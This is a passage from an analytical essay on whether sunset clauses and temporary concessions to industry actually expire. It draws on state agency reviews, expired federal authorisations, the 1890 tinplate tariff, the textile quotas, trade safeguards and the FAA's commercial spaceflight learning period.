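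They prefer an explanation based on bargaining. Once a legislature creates an agency, the governor runs it, and it drifts towards the governor's preferences. Most state legislators work part time and cannot watch it closely. Legislators could cut its budget, but the agency usually sits inside a large department, and nobody believes a threat to defund the whole department over one agency. A sunset review lets legislators threaten that agency alone. Carl Parker, a Texas senator, said that under sunset "even the lowliest legislator can have an impact". The threat is believable because legislatures occasionally carry it out, as Texas did when it let its dental board lapse after the board failed to reach a compromise that legislators wanted.

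If this is right, a sunset clause can work even when the renewal rate is high, because the agency gives way before the date. Baugus and Bose also looked at 15 review reports, a sample they call suggestive but not scientific. Five ended in renewal without significant changes and seven in renewal with significant changes. A legislature would be renewing a concession with changes if it extended an exemption but required new safety reporting from the industry in return. A count of extensions would not show that the terms had changed.

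Industry can bargain too. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which wants smaller government, complains that special interests now use the state's "must pass" renewal bills to make agencies bigger. Provisions that would fail on their own can pass when attached to a bill that legislators feel they have to pass.

### Expired but still funded

In US federal spending, an expiry date can pass with almost no effect. Congress often authorises money for a programme up to a certain year in one law and provides the money in separate laws. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) identified 1,447 authorisations that had expired before fiscal year 2026 began. Congress had nonetheless provided $494 billion for 2026 that the office could link to 512 of them. The office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2023*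 listed 1,108 expired authorisations, so the number has grown by almost a third in three years.

In the Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024*, 49 per cent of the expired authorisations had ended at least a decade earlier, and the oldest had ended in 1980. House and Senate rules restrict spending that lacks a current authorisation, but Congress has often waived them.

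Congress probably keeps more than 35 per cent of expired programmes alive, because the office counts only money that it can clearly match to an authorisation, and in 2024 it found no match for 773 of the expired authorisations. The figures also don't give a renewal rate, because the 1,447 exclude authorisations that Congress renewed on time. The count does show that an expiry date achieves little if the default that follows it has no force. The law that created the programme usually stays in effect, and Congress can still fund the programme. A concession could similarly outlive its date if the full rule legally took effect again but the regulator did not enforce it.

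When temporary tax cuts expire, taxes go up unless Congress acts. Perhaps for that reason, Congress usually acts on the large ones. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, recount that Congress made permanent many of the temporary tax cuts from the 2008–10 economic crisis that were due to expire after 2012. The 2017 tax law had 23 sections that cut individual income taxes until December 2025. Its temporary provisions held the projected ten-year cost to $1.5 trillion, compared with $2.2 trillion for a version without end dates. Critics said at the time that the dates hid the true cost, because a later Congress would probably renew the cuts. In July 2025 Congress made most of them permanent.

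Two famous cases show that legislators can set an end date on a tax provision for a reason unrelated to wanting it to end, but they don't establish how often such provisions are renewed.

*Lasting Legislation*, a law review article, describes the argument by defenders of temporary tax laws that Congress has to account for the cost of a temporary law again each time it extends it, whereas the estimate for a permanent law covers only the first several years. The argument holds only if Congress treats an extension as a new cost. In 2025 the Senate measured its bill against a baseline that assumed the expiring tax cuts would continue, so extending them appeared to cost nothing.

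### Effects on state economies

The boldest claim for sunset laws is that they make states richer. Quandt and Jones (2026), in *An Iridescent Sunset*, estimate that sunset provisions raised a state's annual output per person by $14,000 in 2022 dollars, or 59.8 per cent. They used data on American states from 1963 to 2022 and distinguished between agency-based sunsets, which put agencies up for renewal, rule-based sunsets, which make individual regulations expire, and executive-led sunsets, which a governor imposes.

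Quandt and Jones mainly used difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time in states that adopted a sunset law with changes in similar states that did not. If output per person rose by $10,000 in an adopting state and by $7,000 in the others, the estimated effect of the law would be $3,000. Because states adopted their laws in different years, the researchers used a "staggered" version that measures each state's change from its own adoption date. The result depends on the "parallel trends" assumption that, after adjusting for measured differences, the adopting states would have grown like the others without the law. If a state passed its law just before an oil boom, the estimate could include growth caused by the boom.

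The headline estimate is not believable, and Quandt has published a lower one in his summary for the Archbridge Institute, an average gain of about 27 per cent, or $9,000, within ten years. He adds that the gains tend to taper off after about five years, that the average is meaningfully smaller when states without a good match are excluded, and that some groups of adopters show negative effects. Even a 27 per cent gain would mean about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year for a decade, more than doubling the normal American rate, and closing a few boards seems unlikely to have that effect.

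The result for Tennessee is more plausible. Quandt and Jones compared the state with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other states chosen to closely match Tennessee's economy before it adopted its law. The estimated effect is the gap between Tennessee and the blend afterwards, about $3,000 per person in Tennessee's favor. According to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, the state's 1991 law is unusually strict because new administrative rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. Estimates for New Hampshire and Utah were positive but inconclusive, and Idaho's change was too recent to judge fully. The robust finding therefore comes from one state, and anything else that helped Tennessee after 1991 would also show up in the gap.

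Both authors have an interest in the answer. Quandt is chief economist of the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for such laws, for instance in *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* (2024). Jones used to work there on regulatory policy and now runs a company that sells AI tools for regulatory work to governments, according to Y Combinator's *Vulcan Technologies*. Nextgov's *Inside Virginia’s AI-driven streamlining of regulations* (2025) reports that the company won Virginia's contract to streamline its regulations with AI. These ties are a good reason for someone else to rerun the analysis, but they don't make the estimates wrong, and Quandt and Jones have published their data and code.

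*The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments* (Waller, 2009) found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than others, but the difference could easily have been chance. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, which compares all 50 states, ranks sunset provisions as the most effective review procedure for reducing the amount of regulation. These findings could both be true, since a state can reduce regulation without spending much less.

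Quandt and Jones suggest that the gains from sunset reviews fade because the first reviews remove agencies of little value, and the remaining agencies then learn how to get through a review as the process becomes routine. The slower pace of abolition in Texas fits this explanation. If concessions follow the same pattern, the first expiry date is the most likely to hold, and an industry that has won one extension will find the next one easier to win.

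### Why legislators write an end date

American legislatures have passed temporary laws since colonial times. Gersen writes that most colonial legislatures had a committee to report on temporary laws that needed renewing, and that James Madison persuaded the First Congress to put an end date on a tariff law. Elbridge Gerry, another member, argued that without an end date, the president or a single house could block repeal even if most of Congress wanted it.

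Gersen's explanation is partly about power, because a temporary law gives the next majority a say and strengthens the legislature against the executive. It is partly about learning, because a temporary law lets legislators act on a risk before they understand it well. But he also raises the possibility that temporary laws are easier to pass, or get less scrutiny at renewal. If so, a series of them could keep a bad policy going longer than a permanent law would have.

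Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, tested whether a sunset clause helps a bill become law, using bills from the Congress of 2007–08. Simply comparing bills with and without the clause would be misleading, because legislators may add one when a bill is in trouble. Fagan and Bilgel therefore used the legislator's number of children, which they took to affect the use of sunset clauses but to have no other connection to the bill's chances. They estimate an average effect on passage of 60 per cent across all bills, and about 20 per cent for the bills that had a clause.

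The lower figure is more relevant to laws that legislators actually make temporary. Both figures assume that a legislator's number of children affects a bill's success in no other way. This is questionable because family size may well be correlated with age, religion or party, any of which could affect whether a legislator's bills pass.

In the autumn of 2019, Underhill and Ayres randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read a proposed law about either drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The law was liberal, conservative or politically neutral. It had no sunset clause, an ordinary one, or one that depended on an evaluation of whether the law had worked.

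Sunset clauses did not raise support overall, but both kinds made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws. Conservatives did not become more willing to accept liberal laws. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect because only one side compromises, and they suggest that it could gradually make legislation more conservative. They offer several possible reasons, including that liberals care more about evidence of results, or that Republicans held the White House at the time.

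This need not contradict Fagan and Bilgel. Unlike survey participants, legislators have reasons to like an end date, such as a lower official cost and another chance to bargain. Underhill and Ayres also point out that a bill's sponsors can accept an end date because people who benefit from the law, or come to rely on it, are likely to join the campaign for renewal. In a concession to industry, those people are the firms, much as early protection creates its own lobby in Xu's model.

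### Clauses that did end something

The federal ban on certain assault weapons expired in September 2004, although a majority of senators had voted that March to extend it. They attached a ten-year extension to another gun bill, but the Senate then rejected the whole bill, and the House never voted on renewal. President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension if Congress sent him one.

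Three surveillance powers lapsed on 15 March 2020, including a power to demand business records in terrorism and espionage investigations. Congress had extended them repeatedly since 2006. The House and the Senate passed different versions of a renewal that spring, but House leaders gave up on a final vote after President Trump threatened a veto. Critics in both parties had wanted stronger privacy protections. Investigators could still use the old powers in cases that had begun before the lapse.

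In both episodes, organised groups opposed the law, and its supporters could not get a single bill through every stage. The best-organised group usually wants a concession renewed, and there may be nobody in Congress willing to block the bill.

The end of the Civil Aeronautics Board is a better parallel. The board set airline fares and routes and kept new airlines out, which protected the established ones. In 1978 Congress passed a law that removed these controls in stages and set a date for the board to close, which it did. McKinley, in *Sunrises without Sunsets*, credits an odd coalition that included Senator Edward Kennedy and the board's own chairman. He notes that this was hardly a sunset in the usual sense, because nobody held a periodic review. Congress had already decided to end the protection and set the date to carry out that decision.

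McKinley contrasts this with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which Congress created in 1974 and required to be renewed after four years. At the first review, one senator called it "the most messed-up agency in the Government, bar none", and Congress's own auditors were highly critical. Congress still renewed it in 1978, and there was little discussion of closing it at the next renewal in 1982. Two agencies are too few to settle the matter, but the difference makes sense. If a future legislature must decide again, the beneficiaries get a second chance to win, whereas a phase-out has already taken away part of what they would be defending by the time it ends.

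### From agencies to industry concessions

None of these termination rates can simply be applied to concessions, because closing a licensing board usually removes a rule or moves it elsewhere, while ending a concession restores one. Many licensed professionals also want their board to survive, since it can keep out competitors. Some of the renewals in Baugus and Bose's table may therefore have favoured an industry and others burdened one, and the counts do not separate them.

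The counts also don't record who lobbied, whether the beneficiaries were ready for the provision to expire, or whether anyone independent had checked that they were. Without that information, a renewal that prevented a collapse can't be distinguished from one that a thriving industry won by lobbying. The stakes also differ, since few people would lobby as hard to keep an ad hoc committee in Ohio as to keep a valuable exemption.

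The counts also concern dates, not measured levels of size or ability, so a threshold revision would not appear in them at all.

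## Infant-industry tariffs and temporary trade protection

The U.S. Congress tied a concession to a measured level of domestic output as early as 1890, when it raised the tariff on tinplate, which is thin iron or steel sheet coated with tin. Americans used tinplate for food cans, petroleum containers and roofs, and bought nearly all of it from Wales. The act raised the duty from 1 cent to 2.2 cents a pound on 1 July 1891. But from 1 October 1897, plates below a set weight were to enter duty-free unless American output had reached a third of imports in at least one year.

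### How tinplate got a conditional tariff

An act of 1864 seemed to put a duty of more than 50 per cent on tinplate, but the Treasury Secretary decided that a clerk had misplaced a comma, and moved it by two words. His change left tinplate with a duty of 15 per cent, while other iron and steel products had heavy protection. Three American firms started making tinplate in the early 1870s, when prices were high, but all three had closed by 1877. Would-be producers then spent more than a decade asking Congress and the Treasury for a higher duty.

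In 1890 William McKinley, who chaired the House committee on taxes and represented the part of Ohio where some of the failed firms had been, took up their cause. Even in a protectionist Congress, a higher duty was difficult to pass because there was no domestic production to defend and the users of tinplate, including Standard Oil, the canners and the roofers, were well organised. The House approved it by 150 votes to 149. *The New Competition*, a book published in 1912, describes owners of "supposed tin mines" who lobbied behind the scenes for the industry on condition that raw tin got a duty too, and it treats their arguments as self-interested.

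The condition came from the Senate, where opponents feared that users would pay the duty and get no industry in return. Senator Spooner of Wisconsin proposed the 1897 cut-off to answer them. The producers disliked it but could not refuse. To get Spooner's vote, the first company planning to enter the business also agreed to open its mills to prospective competitors and their engineers.

### Counting the plates

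The President was to decide whether the industry had passed the test and announce the result by proclamation. The test was more generous than a comparison of output and imports in the same year because, as worded, it allowed the industry's best year of output in the six years before 30 June 1897 to be compared with imports in any fiscal year after the act. Congress further lowered the target by excluding from the import total any plate used in exported goods on which the government refunded the duty.

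The act was less clear about what made a plate American. Production had two main stages, rolling the sheet and dipping it in tin, and the sheet accounted for about two thirds of the cost. Many of the new mills only dipped imported Welsh sheet. The act counted plates "produced in the United States" without specifying where the sheet must come from. A separate provision, which let manufacturers count the sheet in tinned goods as tinplate, did require that sheet to be American. On a plain reading, Welsh sheet dipped in Pennsylvania counted. People argued about this at the time. When a London newspaper questioned whether a sample was really American, the manufacturer traced its steel to American ore.

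The Treasury sent a special agent, Ira Ayer, to monitor output. *Costly Tin Plate*, an article critical of the tariff in the *Ann Arbor Argus* of September 1892, cited his finding that 19 manufacturers had made about 3 million pounds in the first quarter of that year. About two thirds of this was terne plate, which is coated with lead and tin. The article put the industry's output so far at about 1 per cent of annual demand. It also printed complaints collected by the users' association, including one from a Boston packing house whose output had fallen from 56,000 cases to 35,345. The association was campaigning against the duty, so these complaints were not a random sample. Ayer was still reporting output in *Special report to Secretary of Treasury*, which covered the year that ended in June 1897, the last year that could count.

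By then the industry had passed easily. Frank Taussig, a Harvard economist, found in *Some Aspects of the Tariff Question* (1915) that it had reached the required third within three years. He put domestic output at 74,300 tons in 1894 and imports at 215,000. By 1896 output had risen to 160,400 tons and imports had fallen to 119,200. Even if officials had excluded three-quarters of the 1896 output because it used foreign sheet, the industry would still have passed.

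The result had no legal effect, because Congress had already replaced the 1890 act, including the clause, in 1894. The Democrats, who had called the duty a "perversion of the Federal taxing power", cut it to 1.2 cents that year. The Republicans raised it to 1.5 cents in 1897, and Congress returned it to 1.2 cents in 1909. None of these later duties depended on how the industry performed. The high rate ended early, and a lower rate with no end date replaced it.

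We therefore can't know whether a President would have let the tariff lapse if the industry had failed. The clause had the right default for that case, because protection ended unless the President found that the industry had passed. But an industry that passed would have kept the full duty indefinitely, so the threshold served only to decide which industries deserved more protection, without identifying any that no longer needed it.

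The measure was also a poor proxy for maturity. The clause compared output with imports, so the high duty helped the industry pass by keeping imports out. A better test would have compared American and Welsh prices. Between 1891 and 1894, American prices exceeded foreign ones by the full amount of the duty, even though output was growing fast. Legislators who use a ratio as a threshold should check whether the concession alone can change it.

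### Did the protection work?

By 1899 American mills supplied nearly 90 per cent of the tinplate market, and the country later exported tinplate, but the industry might have grown without the tariff. The economic historian Douglas Irwin examined how American tinplate production from 1869 to 1913 depended on the tariff, the size of the market, the margin that Welsh producers earned, and how much more American mills paid for iron. He then estimated what would have happened if the duty had stayed at 1 cent instead of rising under the McKinley tariff. Production would have started between 1898 and 1902 and would almost certainly have continued after 1903. By these estimates, the tariff brought the industry forward by about a decade.

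The main obstacle had been expensive iron, partly a result of tariffs. American iron bars cost about 70 per cent more than British ones for most of the 1880s, about 40 per cent more around 1890, and at most 20 per cent more by 1900. Inexperience mattered much less. Irwin found that doubling the total amount of tinplate ever made lowered costs by only about 2 per cent, and that Americans could draw on Welsh experience by hiring Welsh workers. His model suggests that the country would have had a tinplate industry for most of the late nineteenth century if Congress had allowed iron in at the British price.

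Irwin then asked whether getting the industry early was worth the cost. He added the producers' profits to the change in tariff revenue and subtracted what users lost through higher prices. Tinplate had passed Mill's test, but it failed Bastable's because by 1900 the country was between $10 million and $30 million worse off, in 1891 dollars, depending on the interest rate and on what Welsh prices would have been.

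Irwin's estimated date is less certain than his explanation, because he had 45 annual observations and only two occasions on which firms entered the business. Still, a simpler version of his model gives an even earlier start, in 1895–97, and the fall in iron prices is documented. Taussig agreed that cheaper steel was the main cause of the growth, but he viewed the tariff more favorably. American firms had widened the rolls from 18 to 28 inches and introduced machines for tinning, and Welsh firms copied some of their changes. He thought the protectionist had "a strong case", though nobody could prove that these improvements depended on the duty.

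The case for protection is stronger for steel rails than for tinplate. Head (1994), in *Infant Industry Protection in the Steel Rail Industry*, simulated free trade in rails and found that the tariff had a positive but fairly small effect on national welfare. Although learning was strong in this industry, the tariff hurt the railways that bought the rails in both the short run and the long run, so the gain went to others. Irwin objected to Head's assumption that American firms learn from one another but not from British firms. This assumption makes it very hard for a late entrant to catch up, and under free trade the model has no American rail production until almost 1913. Many leaders of the American iron industry had in fact trained in British works.

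People remember the tinplate and rail industries because they grew. Comparing protected industries with unprotected ones across a whole economy avoids choosing only successes. Krueger and Tuncer did this for Turkey in *An empirical test of the infant industry argument* (1982). They reasoned that if the protected industries were real infants, their productivity should rise faster than that of unprotected industries. They found no tendency for this to happen, but they did not test the difference statistically.

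Harrison (1994) reanalysed the Turkish results and, on some measures, found a positive correlation, with productivity growing faster in industries that had more protection. In their reply, Krueger and Tuncer called the difference too small to make protection worthwhile. Both points can be right, because protected industries may improve somewhat faster while consumers pay far more than the improvement is worth. The correlation also doesn't show that protection caused the improvement, since officials may have protected industries that already looked promising. The average doesn't rule out individual successes either, and Xu notes that Krueger and Tuncer never claimed that Turkey had no infant industries.

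Irwin compared protection with productivity growth in 14 American industries from 1899 to 1909. He found a correlation of 0.27, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample that small. He concluded that such broad comparisons reveal little and that individual cases are more informative.

### Did the protection end?

An industry can mature under a tariff and still keep it. The lobbying models described earlier predict that a successful industry will be especially good at keeping its protection, so how long a tariff lasts is weak evidence of whether it worked. Economists nonetheless often treat long-lasting protection as evidence that its infant-industry justification was false.

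By 1911 American tinplate prices had fallen almost to the foreign level. Standard Oil, which had long imported tinplate for its export cans because the government refunded the duty, had switched to American suppliers. Taussig concluded that the reason for the duty had "quite ceased", but the duty remained. In 1898 a promoter had merged nearly all the producers into the American Tin Plate Company, which controlled 95 per cent of output and raised its prices to the limit that the tariff allowed. *The Tin Plate Trust*, an attack on the company by the free trader Holt, argued that the tariff had fostered the monopoly as well as the industry. New competitors eventually brought prices down, which suggests that the monopoly depended on more than the tariff.

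Taussig also noticed that the manufacturers claimed to have moved far ahead of the Welsh when they talked about their achievements, but when the tariff came up, they said that their machines were the same as those in Wales, that their wages were twice as high, and that any cut would ruin them. The models of hidden progress would predict this behavior. Output more than doubled in the two years after the duty was cut in 1894. Steel was getting cheaper at the same time, which helped the mills manage with a lower duty, but they had an interest in denying that they could.

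Other American tariffs had very different outcomes. Congress reduced the duty on steel rails in stages and finally removed it, and the industry survived. Congress raised the silk duty to 60 per cent during the Civil War purely to raise revenue. Half a century later, after a reform that supposedly cut tariffs radically, most silk fabrics were still taxed at 45 per cent, although output had grown from almost nothing to $172 million a year by 1910.

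Brazil began reserving its market for small computers for domestic firms in the 1970s, and a 1984 law extended this protection for eight years, with it set to expire in October 1992. The policy created a domestic industry, but Eduardo Luzio and Shane Greenstein, who studied Brazilian microcomputers in the 1990s, found that the machines still lagged those sold abroad in price and performance, despite improving quickly. The industry might therefore have struggled without protection, and the commitment models predict that protection for such industries will be renewed.

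Brazil let the reserve expire on time anyway. The United States had threatened trade sanctions over it in the 1980s, Brazilian businesses were tired of paying high prices for old technology, and a new president, Fernando Collor, was opening the whole economy to imports, so it is hard to say how much the expiry date itself contributed. The date probably helped, because supporters of the reserve would have needed a new law to keep it.

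A 1991 law replaced the computer makers' protection with tax relief for firms that made their products in Brazil and spent money on research there. The relief was supposed to last until 1999, but legislators extended it repeatedly, eventually to 2029. After the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against the scheme, Brazil redesigned it in 2019 as a system of tax credits and kept the 2029 date. The full entry for the original law is therefore "ended on time, then replaced", and the replacement has already lasted much longer than the original law's eight years.

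### The textile quotas of 1961 to 2005

Rich countries' quotas on imported textiles began as a temporary measure and lasted more than four decades. In 1961 importing and exporting countries agreed on a one-year arrangement for cotton, to give mills in rich countries time to adjust to cheap imports. A five-year arrangement replaced it in 1962, and governments extended that one until 1973. The Multi-Fibre Arrangement of 1974 added wool and synthetic fibres. It was meant to last four years, but governments kept renewing it until the end of 1994. At each renewal the mills could say they needed more time, and the quotas often became broader or stricter.

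Developing countries finally obtained an end to the quotas in the negotiations that created the WTO. The Agreement on Textiles and Clothing took effect in 1995 and gave importing countries ten years to bring textiles under ordinary trade rules. They had to free 16 per cent of this trade, measured by 1990 volumes, at the start, another 17 per cent in 1998 and 18 per cent more in 2002. The remaining 49 per cent could wait until the last day, 1 January 2005.

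The phase-out was weaker than it looks because each importing country could choose which products to free first. The United States and the European Union mostly chose products they had not restricted, and kept the valuable quotas to the end. Meeting the required percentages therefore did little to prepare the mills. Nearly all of the industry's protection was still in place in 2004, and textile associations from many countries campaigned to keep the quotas for another three years. Some poorer exporting countries were sympathetic, since the quotas had guaranteed them a share of the market that China might otherwise take.

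The quotas nevertheless ended on the promised day. The agreement ruled out an extension, and changing it would have required the consent of countries that had made their own concessions in return for the 2005 date. The exporters could also bring a case at the WTO. These constraints provided the outside enforcement that the commitment models require. The timing makes this fairly persuasive evidence for those models, because the same industry had won repeated renewals before 1995 and failed when it needed those countries' consent.

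When China joined the WTO in 2001, it accepted a special rule that let other members restrict its textiles until the end of 2008. Chinese exports surged in early 2005, and both the EU and the United States soon negotiated new limits. The European limits expired as scheduled at the end of 2007, and the American ones at the end of 2008.

### Antidumping orders and safeguards

Two current forms of trade protection, both limited by WTO rules, come with a promised review or end, and their records are very different. An antidumping order puts extra duties on goods that foreign firms sell below their home price or below cost, if the sales injure domestic producers. A safeguard restricts imports of a product when a surge in them has seriously harmed the domestic industry, even if nobody has traded unfairly.

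| | American antidumping order | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| First term | Five years | Up to four years |
| Longest possible total | No limit | Eight years, or ten in a developing country |
| During the term | The duty follows estimates of dumping | The restriction must loosen at regular intervals |
| Grounds for continuing | Dumping and injury would probably continue or return | The industry still needs help and is adjusting |
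| Exporters affected | Those in the named countries | Generally those in all countries |
| Price of using it | Nothing owed to exporting countries | Compensation, or possible retaliation |

In 1998 the United States began holding "sunset reviews" of its antidumping orders every five years, as WTO rules required. In the first round it ended roughly half of the older orders, many of them because no American producer defended them. Since then it has usually continued more than four in five of the orders it reviewed. If 80 per cent of orders survive each review, an order will last 25 years on average, and about 41 per cent will still be in force after 20 years. An order on Japanese steel strand for reinforcing concrete dates from 1978 and was still in force in the 2020s.

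The average age of the orders in force makes them look more temporary than they are, because it mostly reflects how recently they began. The United States has issued so many new orders since 2015 that the total has more than doubled, and many of the new ones have faced only one review or none.

Formally, an order ends by default, but a producer who wants to keep it needs only to respond to the notice of review. The Commerce Department then predicts whether dumping would continue or return without the order, and the International Trade Commission predicts whether the domestic industry would suffer injury. As a matter of policy, the department treats continued dumping under the order as a sign that dumping will go on. If foreign firms stopped dumping and their sales fell sharply, it treats that as a sign that they can't compete without dumping, so an exporter can lose either way. When Argentina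 challenged the policy at the WTO in the early 2000s, it pointed out that the department had found dumping likely in every review in which an American producer took part.

The Trade Commission sometimes ends an order that the Commerce Department would have continued, so sunset review is not entirely a formality. But neither agency considers whether the industry has used its five years well. Antidumping law treats the duty as a remedy for unfair pricing, so there is no obvious reason for it to expire while the unfair pricing might resume. On that view, a high rate of continuation is not a broken promise.

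Safeguards usually end. The United States imposed eight between 1995 and 2018, and none is still in force. In 1998, President Clinton ended one of them, on brooms made of broom corn, ahead of schedule because he found that the industry had not made enough effort to adjust. In the models in the earlier section, the threat to end protection for this reason is hard to believe, but here a government carried it out. However, broom making was a tiny industry, so it was easy to be strict with it.

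In 2002 President George W. Bush imposed safeguard tariffs of up to 30 per cent on steel imports for three years. The WTO ruled against them, and the EU prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports. Bush withdrew the tariffs in December 2003, 16 months early, saying they had achieved their purpose. American manufacturers that used steel had also lobbied hard against them, so he faced organised opposition at home as well as enforcement from abroad.

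Safeguards probably expire more reliably than antidumping orders mainly because they have a maximum length. A government can continue an antidumping order within the rules, but keeping a safeguard for a ninth year would break them. The gradual loosening of safeguards probably helps too, as with the phase-out of airline controls. Exporters also have more influence over safeguards, because a safeguard generally affects all of them at once and their governments may be able to retaliate, whereas an antidumping order may affect a few firms in one country.

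The comparison still makes safeguards look better than they are, because industries choose which kind of protection to ask for, and those that want it for a long time will prefer antidumping. Governments have imposed more than 4,000 antidumping measures since 1995 and only around 200 safeguards. If every antidumping order expired after eight years, some of the same industries would presumably seek a third kind of protection. In 2018, for example, the United States put tariffs on steel under a national security law that sets no time limit.

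### Washing machines and solar panels

The American safeguard tariff on washing machines began in February 2018 and expired in February 2023, three years before the legal maximum. It followed years of complaints by Whirlpool. The company already had antidumping orders against Samsung and LG, but the two Korean companies had moved production from country to country to avoid them. The safeguard tariff started at 20 per cent on the first 1.2 million machines imported each year and 50 per cent on the rest. Both rates fell every year, and were down to 15 and 35 per cent when the government extended the safeguard in 2021 at Whirlpool's request.

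By then Samsung and LG had opened factories in South Carolina and Tennessee. A tariff on imports could no longer keep Whirlpool's main rivals out of the market, so Whirlpool had less reason to want one. The government could count the new factories as a success, but the economists Aaron Flaaen, Ali Hortaçsu and Felix Tintelnot estimated that the tariffs raised washing machine prices by about 12 per cent, and that buyers paid roughly $815,000 a year for each job created.

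The solar safeguard lasted the full eight years. It started at 30 per cent and fell by five percentage points a year. The first 2.5 gigawatts of imported cells, the parts that turn light into electricity, were exempt. When the first term ended in 2022, American factories were assembling more panels than before, but none was making the standard silicon cells. Producers asked for more time, the Trade Commission supported them, and President Biden extended the tariff for four years at just under 15 per cent.

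The government changed the tariff's terms several times. It exempted two-sided panels in 2019, tried to end that exemption, restored it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2024. It also raised the duty-free limit for cells to 5 gigawatts and then to 12.5. Most of these changes favoured companies that install solar panels or assemble them from imported cells. These companies had become a strong lobby against the tariff.

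The safeguard reached its maximum legal length in February 2026. American producers had prepared for this by asking for antidumping and anti-subsidy duties. In 2025 the government imposed them on solar cells and panels from Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, which had supplied most American imports. These duties have no maximum length, and their first review is due in 2030.

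## Temporary exemptions from regulation for young industries

Foreign governments helped end the textile quotas and the 2002 steel tariffs, but they seldom care about another country's domestic safety rules or taxes. Whether a suspended rule or tax returns therefore depends mostly on the legislature that suspended it. The U.S. Congress has granted three well-known temporary exemptions, to private spaceflight companies, Internet providers and the nuclear industry. All three lasted past their first end date, but famous cases like these don't show how often such exemptions do so.

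### The spaceflight learning period

SpaceShipOne, the first privately built craft to carry a person into space, flew in June 2004. That December, Congress gave the Department of Transportation authority over the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft during launch and re-entry, which the department exercises through its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But Congress barred the department from using most of that authority for eight years. The ban, usually called the "learning period", was meant to let companies develop their craft without rules that might burden a new market.

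The FAA may still restrict a design or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone aboard, or has come close to doing so. It can also protect the public on the ground, and it already requires life support and fire suppression because a disabled crew could endanger other people. Passengers sign a form acknowledging that the government has not certified the craft as safe.

Congress has moved the end date at least eight times. Most of the dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's overview, *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025).

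| Congress acted | New end date | Law that carried the extension |
|---|---|---|
| February 2012 | 1 October 2015 | Renewal of the FAA's powers and funding |
| September 2015 | 1 April 2016 | Short extension of aviation programmes |
| November 2015 | 1 October 2023 | Commercial space law |
| September 2023 | 1 January 2024 | Stopgap spending law |
| December 2023 | 9 March 2024 | Short extension of aviation programmes |
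| March 2024 | 11 May 2024 | Short extension of aviation programmes |
| May 2024 | 1 January 2025 | Renewal of the FAA's powers and funding |
| December 2024 | 1 January 2028 | Annual defence law |

The ban was originally set to last eight years and will have lasted 23 if it ends on the currently scheduled date. Only three of the eight extensions added more than a year. The short ones in 2023 and 2024 mostly kept the ban in place while Congress argued about a larger aviation bill.

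### Readiness without a pass mark

The space law of November 2015 came closest to tying the ban to the industry's progress. It required the FAA to report "key industry metrics" that might show when companies and the government were ready for a new safety framework, and required an independent assessment before the ban ended.

The FAA produced its three sets of indicators in 2017. The first was about the industry itself, including why people were flying, how many suppliers there were, whether insurers would cover the flights and whether there was evidence of unsafe operations. The second was about the industry's own safety work, such as sharing accident data, agreeing on voluntary standards and letting outsiders check compliance. The third was about the FAA's expertise and legal authority.

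None of the indicators had a pass mark. Most began with "the extent to which", and the FAA explained that it wanted to give Congress "maximum flexibility". One indicator of the government's readiness to leave the learning period was the status of the learning period itself, so Congress could lower the government's assessed readiness by extending the ban.

A numerical safety threshold would have been hard to choose. By May 2025, American companies had made 36 licensed or permitted crewed suborbital flights, which reach space without going into orbit. The one disaster was a 2014 test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo, which killed one pilot and injured the other. That is a failure rate of 2.78 per cent, but so small a sample is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 0.1 per cent to above 14 per cent. NASA nevertheless requires designs for craft that carry its own astronauts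 to show an estimated risk of losing the crew no higher than 1 in 270.

The RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, carried out the independent assessment. In *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, Ligor, Miller and colleagues (2023) reviewed documents and interviewed people in industry, government and standards bodies. They found some progress on voluntary standards, but the consensus was that "significant work remains to be done". They could not directly assess individual companies' safety practices because the companies treated that information as proprietary. Many of the FAA's indicators were too vague to measure, and interviewees struggled to name any clear threshold for readiness.

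Ligor and colleagues still advised Congress to let the ban expire, but they proposed no specific rules and did not say when the FAA should issue any. Letting the ban expire would not bring immediate rules, because the FAA would still have to write them, and it expected the process, starting with advice from an industry committee, to take about five years. Most of the people interviewed also rejected treating the whole industry as either ready or not, since some operations might suit some kinds of rules before others did.

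The FAA paid for the assessment, which also recommended more resources for the FAA. But Congress had ordered the work, and the assessors criticised the agency's indicators rather harshly, so I see little sign that they wrote what the FAA wanted.

SpaceX, Blue Origin and Virgin Galactic all asked for a longer learning period at a Senate hearing in autumn 2023, as Payload reported in *Space Travel Needs More Time to Take Off, Companies Argue*. Kevin McCarthy had introduced a House bill that September to add eight years. The Alliance for Space Development likewise asked for at least eight more years in its advocacy paper, *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent*, and for the consent forms to stay indefinitely.

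The spaceflight companies' best argument against early regulation was that their craft differed widely in design. A SpaceX executive warned the Senate that early rules could "risk freezing the industry at an early stage" and block technologies that would make flights safer. He also called the FAA "overwhelmed" by its existing licensing work. An official committee of industry advisers thought the industry would not be ready for regulation until flights were routine and frequent, "which could take decades".

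The FAA replied that it would set performance requirements and let companies choose how to meet them, which should leave room for new designs. It also argued that the ban might be holding back voluntary standards, because companies had no upcoming rule to prepare for. Ligor and colleagues gave this some support, since they did not find that the ban had helped standards develop. The FAA's position is more persuasive because the law requires it to promote commercial spaceflight as well as safety.

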